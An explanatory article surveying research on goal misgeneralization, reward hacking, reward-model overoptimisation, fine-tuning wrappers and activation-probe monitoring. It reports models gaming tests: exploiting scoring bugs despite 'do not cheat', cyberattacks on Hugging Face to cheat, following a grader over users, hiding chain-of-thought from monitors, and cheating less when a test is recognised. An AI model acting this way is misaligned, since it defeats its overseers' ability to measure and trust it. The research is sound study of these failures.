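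regret(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here *V* is expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the policy's regret on whichever mix of levels makes that regret largest.

A mouse might learn to go to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually lies. Its regret is zero when the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse earns nothing where a good policy would earn almost the full reward, so its regret is high. An adversary, a part of the training program that picks levels with high regret, will keep presenting such mazes until going to the corner is no longer rewarded.

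Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two results. The first assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that ordinary training stops within some margin ε of the best average reward. If the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal throughout. In the coin example, a training run that stopped at 99% of the best score could have ended with the policy that runs to the right.

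They also proved that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible earns within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of levels, including any it meets after training. Because the policy observes which level it is on, one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix.

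The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to choose from a range of levels that includes the deployment levels, and the reward must be correct even on the unusual levels in that range. Designers who can meet these conditions have already done much of the work, but with this method they don't need to know in advance what the wrong goal will be or which levels would expose it.

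The experiments used three small grid worlds. Revealing levels made up zero to 10% of the total, or all of it in some runs. Ordinary training needed about 10% in the corner maze and in a version of keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked with 1%. The best method replayed high-regret levels, made small edits to them and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

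Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can already solve each level, which is possible for a small maze but not for most real tasks. The practical alternative compares the agent's recent scores with its best score ever on that level. With this estimate, the same method performed worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate missed much of the regret. If no training level distinguished the goals, the adversary could find such a level only if its edits could create one.

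An agent in an unfamiliar situation could also ask a supervisor what to do. Trinh and colleagues found that asking for help consistently improved results in CoinRun. However, agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes.

### Do language models do the same thing?

Shah and colleagues gave an early example of goal misgeneralization. They showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked problems that required asking for the values of two unknown variables before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

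They were less sure about InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training had rewarded informative answers to harmless questions, and the model then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like that one, in which case the reward was at fault. The same uncertainty applies to most odd behaviour in commercial models, because outsiders seldom know exactly what the training rewarded.

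Recent experiments avoid the doubt by controlling the training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always A. The feedback was accurate every time, yet the models learned to choose answers by their position. This closely resembles the example of the coin at the end of the level. The training also changed the models' behaviour on kinds of data it had not included.

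*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Cambridge researchers, describes a small Gemma model fine-tuned to behave in two ways. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical, and the model took each role about half the time. The team then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model could still do the B questions, but training had selected the Alice role, which refused them.

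Another of their set-ups used years as labels. Training on tasks marked 2025 left the model underperforming on those marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would always be a year behind. Barzdukas and colleagues created these splits deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. Their results, like the always-A experiment, show that correct rewards can produce this failure in a language model, but not how often it happens by accident.

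Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects, is closely related to goal misgeneralization. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses the two together. However, the work reported in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) doesn't fit the strict definition of goal misgeneralization, because the researchers trained the models to behave badly on the narrow task.

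Goal misgeneralization can do more harm in language models that carry out long tasks, because a small error in the goal can affect many later actions before anyone notices. Some developers use process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning as well as the result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. That evidence doesn't show that they would catch an agent that pursues the wrong objective over many steps.

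## Reward hacking and learned reward models

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though their reward function was correct. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flawed reward function, as the hospital model did when it left the sepsis patient until last. An agent in a boat-racing game did the same when it went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Researchers had collected such cases for years before *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov worked on the paper with Joar Skalse of Oxford and Nikolaus Howe of Mila.

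### The definition, on three policies

Call the reward the designers care about the true reward, and the one they train on the proxy. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains a π and a π′ such that

*J*proxy(π′) > *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π′) < *J*true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes performance worse. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues deliberately did not make the definition depend on whether training would ever make the switch, because nobody can reliably predict the path training takes.

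Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is one point for each clean room. We can then compare two proxy rewards on three policies.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy counting only the attic | Proxy counting the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

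The proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. A robot that gives up the bedroom and kitchen to clean the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1, while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable here. It gives the first two policies the same reward although their true rewards differ, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Small changes to the true reward can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the true rewards are 2.5 and 3.

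### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Now suppose the robot can choose at random, and it cleans only the attic 90% of the time and all three rooms 10% of the time. The proxy that counts two rooms gives this policy 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the true reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every time scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching from that policy to the random one therefore gains 0.1 on the proxy but loses 0.8 of true reward, so the proxy is safe only if the robot can't mix its policies.

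The main theorem generalises this. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The set of policies must contain an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. Two reward functions are then unhackable on that set of policies only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with certain probabilities, meets the condition, so an unhackable proxy for a non-trivial true reward must either rank those policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial itself.

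The proof relies on visit counts. For a policy π, let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the number of times it can expect to take action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. Then

*J*(π) = sum over all *s* and *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*)

Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. *J* is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so for each reward function it rises at a constant rate in one fixed direction. Because the set of policies contains an open set, there is at least one policy from which small adjustments can reach every neighbouring point.

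Suppose the true reward is the distance north, and the proxy is the distance north plus the distance east. Two steps east and one step south raise the proxy by 1 and lower the true reward by 1. A route like this exists whenever the two functions slope in different directions, even by a single degree. There is no such route if they slope the same way, in which case they rank every policy identically, or if one of them is flat. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar picture to show that errors in an agent's model of its environment cause the same problem as errors in its reward.

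Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds even for only those policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains an open set.

When the set of policies is finite, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, because the policy that a harmful change would lead to may not be in the set. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the slope of the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in its ranking. At that point they tie, and a proxy that differs from the true reward only in tying them can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. On a line, two reward functions must rank the policies in the same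 order or in opposite orders, unless one of them values all the policies equally.

The exception covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, since that set is finite. But it is little help in practice, because neural networks usually output probabilities and training adjusts them by tiny amounts, which is the situation the theorem covers.

### Does the definition condemn too much?

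A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies, out of infinitely many, in opposite order. This holds even if the loss is tiny and training never comes near that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is "arguably too strict". In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes might have a possible policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. That policy counts against the dishwashing reward, although nobody needs to worry that training will miss it. The researchers suggested ignoring small losses, or weighting each pair by how likely training is to encounter it.

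Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with success under that behaviour. The definition therefore needs a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward (*r* > 0) over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

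In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is shorter, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well in ordinary traffic. But when the researchers optimised for average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

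The definition also leads to a remedy. Let χ² measure how far the trained policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. With both rewards in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

If *r* is 0.8 and both the proxy gain and χ² are 1, then the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. So the designer should train for proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The results below are median true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

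| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the glucose task, penalising only changes in the actions didn't improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, but it can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

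These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on *r*, which a designer can't calculate without some access to the true reward. Even so, their definition seems better for deciding whether to train on a particular proxy, because it allows that a proxy could be good. It also makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxies are not hackable in this weaker sense.

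### How a reward model learns from comparisons

No one can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The usual method assumes that if the model gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

probability that a person prefers answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₂ − *r*₁)))

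An answer that scores one point more than another should be preferred 73% of the time, and answers with equal scores should each be preferred half the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is the reward used to train the language model, commonly with an algorithm called PPO. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values.

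Both methods search for answers with high scores, and some answers score highly because the reward model overrates them. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Then an answer that scores two points above average has an expected quality only one point above average. Searching harder finds answers with higher scores, which also have larger errors on average.

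That explains a disappointing gain, though not a decline, because quality would still rise with the score at half the rate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found an actual decline. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxies on 90,000 of its choices, optimised against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling the curve was

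gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they went up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting point at *d* = α/β. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, hacking begins only past α/β, by which time the developer has lost the whole gain.

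Bigger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size was hardly better than chance. Larger language models did not overshoot more than smaller ones. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

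### Asking five reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates a bad answer, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in Krueger's group, with Robert Kirk of University College London, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They reused the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so in half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the gold model's choices to simulate this.

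Each ensemble had five reward models, *R*₁ to *R*₅, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Disagreement among them is a rough sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge. Besides simply averaging the scores, the team tried two cautious ways to combine them for a prompt *q* and an answer *a*:

worst case: *R*(*q*, *a*) = lowest of *R*₁(*q*, *a*), …, *R*₅(*q*, *a*)

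uncertainty-weighted: *R*(*q*, *a*) = mean of the *R*ᵢ(*q*, *a*) − λ × variance of the *R*ᵢ(*q*, *a*)

Suppose all five models give a sound answer 3 points, while a flawed answer gets 8 from one model and 2 from each of the others. The flawed answer has a higher average score than the sound one (3.2 against 3) but a lower worst-case score (2 against 3). The variance of its scores is 5.76, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 0.32, compared with 3 for the sound answer.

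Coste and colleagues tested best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 data-centre GPU, which was a lot for a lab with so few GPUs. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious method overshot, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy.

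Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced the overshoot but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times when training used the average score, but only by about 20% when it used the uncertainty penalty. Training on the average apparently favored answers that some of the models scored too highly. Four or five models were enough, and a larger reward model or more data gave further gains.

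Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with different models and reduced the compute needed by giving one network three outputs, each acting as a separate reward model. It reports that this closed most of the gap to a full ensemble, but outputs that share nearly all of a network could easily make the same mistakes.

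### When all five are wrong

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined that risk at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, using choices made by people rather than by a gold model. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 answers.

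An ensemble gains more when its members differ more. In a summarisation test, reward models picked the best of *n* sampled summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary from the starting model. The pick scored higher in 85.3% of cases with a typical single reward model, 87.3% with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles with shared pretraining, which take far less compute to build.

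Some errors remained in every ensemble. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of the answers were lists and people showed no preference for them, but after reinforcement learning the share of lists rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few mistakes. All members of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

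Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about familiar examples that are hard to rank. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation moves the language model towards outputs of this unfamiliar kind.

This limits what the Cambridge result can show, because the judge in that experiment was another reward model, which may well have shared some of the proxies' blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect: a judge that had not been trained on their preference data detected more reward hacking than one that had. Ensembles help against errors that differ from one model to the next, but not against errors that all the models learned.

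### Reward hacking in commercial models

OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on the resulting text, which strengthened the tendency. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment spread in much the same way.

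In most of the worrying cases, a program calculates the score, often by running tests on code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code instead of solving the problem. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed they knew users didn't want it. On one METR task that Rogero cites, the rate of reward hacking was 80%. It was still 80% with the added instruction "Please do not cheat", and 95% with an instruction to use only the methods the designer probably intended.

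Cheating by AI models became more elaborate in 2026. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark, and the auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful runs. In July, OpenAI models launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. They had already spent over two months exploiting an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI discovered this in early July, revoked their access and fixed the flaws, but continued the training. Within days the models found another way to use the system. An ensemble of reward models would have done little to prevent any of this, because the scores did not come from a learned reward model.

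A model might cheat because it has learned particular tricks, or because it has learned to seek a high score by any means. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tried to distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning the o3 model on invented facts about what its grader rewards. A model might change its behaviour to match these facts only because it infers that users want the same thing, so OpenAI made the grader's preference conflict with that of the user or the developer. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference, according to Rogero. This resembles goal misgeneralization, with the score itself as the unintended goal.

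The evidence is mixed on whether better models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and another in which they cheat less. Tests that are harder to exploit reduce the problem. Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. But if they use the monitor's output as a training signal, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

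Some of the newest models do much better on tests designed to catch reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests models in 25 scenarios where they could game the scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

A low cheating rate on a test for reward hacking may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate of about 10% across a set of environments built to tempt it, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of those environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version,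 Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, however, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, and peralice's impression was that it does so about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

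## What training changes inside a model

Two models can perform identically on every test yet have learned different things, and the difference may appear only after release. Krueger's students therefore also examined the inside of networks to see what training had changed.

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. To find out what they contain, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. Suppose they want to know whether the hospital model registers that a patient is an infant. They run the model on many patients' records, save the activations *a* from one layer, and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring this expression close to 1 for infants and close to 0 for everyone else:

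probability of infant = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *a* + *b*)))

Here *w* · *a* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe also works on patients who weren't in its training data, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

But the model may not use that information. The hospital model receives each patient's date of birth, so its activations could carry the birth month through several layers without affecting the ranking. To show that a model uses something, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network's record of the cheese. Mechanistic interpretability has the larger aim of working out the steps by which a network turns its input into its output.

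### A plan that nobody built in

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both probes and interventions on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in world model, which some agents use to plan by predicting where each move would lead. After 250 million moves of reinforcement learning, it played as if it planned, but a big enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same play.

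Each of the network's three layers has 32 activations for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes on these activations to predict the direction in which the agent would next step onto a given square, or next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. Each probe had only 160 weights. They did far better than probes trained directly on the board, so the forecasting had happened in the network rather than in the probe.

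The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent dropped a short route that was blocked and found a longer one. The routes improved when the team made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it extra computation.

For the intervention, the team designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at every square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's weights for the direction that leads along it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

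| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route: probe's weights | Random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of weights. For random weights, the standard deviation across sets was as high as 38 percentage points, so some random sets also diverted the agent quite often. For the probe's weights it was at most about 2 points, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to disturbance alone.

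The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual levels in which the agent changed course. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Still, training on reward alone produced planning in this agent. If an agent like this learned the wrong goal, it could plan ahead to achieve it.

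### Old skills under new behaviour

Companies fine-tune language models to stop them from doing harmful things they learned from their original training text. Fine-tuning might delete those abilities or only stop the model from using them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using models small enough that they could examine their internal workings.

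One model learned several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter was *a* in 99.9% of its counting exercises and *b* in the rest. The team then fine-tuned it to count *b*s, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. If a string has four *a*s and five *b*s, the model can get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one, but with four *a*s and nine *b*s, this shortcut still gives five. The fine-tuned model counted *b*s well only where the pattern held, and its accuracy at counting *a*s collapsed.

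However, the old skill was still there. A probe could read the number of *a*s from the activations. When the team deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model got better at counting *a*s again and worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a wrapper, a thin layer of changes over an ability that remains. Retraining the model to count *a*s took about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that started out counting *b*s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step).

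The counting task favours this result because the shortcut depends on counting *a*s, so fine-tuning was likely to preserve that skill. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Jain and colleagues took models that write simple English stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, and then retrained them to put twists back in. One of these models began the retraining with twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose original training data contained no twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control.

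Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each one is based on very few stories, so the gap between 56% and 31% could be a difference of four stories. But the team tried six versions of the fine-tuning, and after 30 steps all six models were ahead of the control, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed a model's existing skills more at a tenth of the original learning rate than at a hundredth, so how much of those skills survives depends on the learning rate. If safety training mostly adds a wrapper around those skills, someone who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could remove the wrapper by accident. The risk is greatest for models with public weights, because anyone can retrain them.

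### Learning which sources to believe

Earlier training can also affect what a model takes from later text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this by giving famous people invented names. They introduced each name with one of two random six-character tags, called R (reliable) and U (unreliable) here.

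In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model reads definitions tagged R, such as "R xyz Cleopatra". In separate examples it reads questions and answers about xyz, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". The answers are true of Cleopatra, so the definition helps to predict them. The model also reads definitions tagged U, such as "U abc Socrates", which don't help because the answers about abc are false of Socrates. They might say, for instance, that abc lived in the UK.

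In the second stage, the team trained the model on new definitions, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie", but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and its training loss was almost the same for both. The team then asked it about the new names, counting an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition. The model did better on names tagged R than on names tagged U. For example, it might say "King" instead of "Scientist" when asked what qwe did.

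Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had set that as an objective. The main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 4,000 famous people, and they repeated it 20 times with new random strings. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when they asked directly for the person's name. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

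When asked directly for the name, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those tagged R, which doesn't fit the idea that it had simply learned to trust R. The team couldn't explain this result.

They could partly explain the main effect. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. After the first stage, R definitions pushed the weights in a direction more similar to that of questions about the same name than U definitions did. Learning an R definition therefore also helped the model answer the questions. The team also tested whether the model retrieved the tag when it answered. This seems unlikely, because a probe trained on the activations at that moment couldn't identify which tag had introduced a name. The probe's failure is only some evidence that the information is missing, since a more complex classifier might find it.

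The same process could teach a model about itself. If text about how developers test and monitor AI looks like text that was useful before, a model may learn it more readily. The team saw this as a possible reason to remove such material from training data. Work on alignment pretraining is also concerned with what models read about AI.

### A record of when the model learned something

In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Richard Turner of the Machine Learning Group, and Krueger studied whether a model's activations also reveal when it learned a fact. They again gave famous people invented names, this time 16,000 of them. They divided the names into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on one group after another. Then they asked the model what each name meant, recorded its activations, and averaged them for each group.

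In a suitable two-dimensional view, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. Four separate runs with different names gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning. A probe could tell names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names left out of the probe's training. When the team mixed all six groups from the start, probes did no better than chance.

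The order on the line mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on each group. When the team trained again on an earlier group, that group's average moved to the "most recent" end. More training on a group also pushed its average in that direction. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because a probe could still tell the first group from the last with 63% accuracy after 30 further passes through all the groups mixed together, when every name had appeared in training equally recently.

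The team tested whether the probe was only detecting that the model was more confident about recent names, or that its activations were larger for them. They selected names so that the groups matched on six statistics of the activations, and separately on seven statistics of the model's output, including measures of confidence. At most positions in the text, probes did about as well with these matched names as with a random selection of the same size.

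Krasheninnikov and colleagues also took a model that had learned two groups of names, one after the other, and fine-tuned it to state which group a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of this fine-tuning. So a model can learn to report the order in which it learned the groups, although the researchers don't claim that models use this information in ordinary operation.

A model that could detect that it had learned a batch of facts together, late in training, might treat them as less reliable. This could spoil some safety experiments, such as the one in which OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on invented facts about its grader, because the experimenters would misread the model's response. Nobody has yet shown a model doing this.

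### How much does good behaviour prove?

The work on fine-tuning, tags and training order all supports the claim that good behaviour after tuning is weak evidence about what a model has learned. A developer who tested the letter-counting model would have wrongly concluded that it could no longer count *a*s. The training loss would not have shown that a model was absorbing some definitions more than others.

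These results may not apply to safety training in large models, since counting letters is very different from refusing to help with a weapon, and most of the models tested had fewer than three billion parameters. However, implicit meta-learning grew stronger with model size, and the training-order signal also appeared in a model with eight billion parameters. Jailbreaks of commercial models would occur if safety training left harmful abilities in place, but also if it deleted an ability in some contexts and missed others, so they don't settle whether there is a wrapper.

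The objection that a probe finds only a correlation is fair, but it applies to some of these results much more than others. Jain and colleagues deleted neurons and Bush and colleagues changed activations, and in both cases behaviour changed as predicted. The experiment with tags used new random strings each time, so the difference must have come from the first stage of training, even if the mechanism is uncertain. The objection applies most to the training-order result, which shows that the information is present and that a model can learn to report it, but gives no evidence that the information normally affects anything.

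The claim also doesn't imply that a model intends to use the abilities it retains. A wrapper may be good enough if nobody can retrain the model or find a prompt that gets round it. A company that keeps its weights private mainly needs to know how well the wrapper holds up, and ordinary tests measure that only for the situations they include.

### Watching activations during use

If tests before release can miss so much, developers need to keep monitoring a model while people use it. They can have another language model read every conversation, but that is expensive. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead used probes to look for high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's output could lead to significant harm. The four first authors did the work at LASR Labs, a research programme, and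 Krasheninnikov was the Cambridge author.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, which were everyday and high-stakes messages in varied styles and languages. The team removed ambiguous cases and ones that a simple word count could classify. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the team checked a sample by hand. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, at layer 31 of 80.

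Given a random high-stakes example and a random low-stakes one, the probe would score the high-stakes one higher more than 91% of the time. It performed on par with medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using about a millionth of the computation. It needs so little because it reuses activations the model already computes. Outside users who can't see the activations can't save computation this way.

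The probe does less well when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes examples, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If a service handled a million conversations a day and 1% were high-stakes, the probe would catch 4,300 of the 10,000 high-stakes conversations at that threshold. It would also flag 9,900 low-stakes ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

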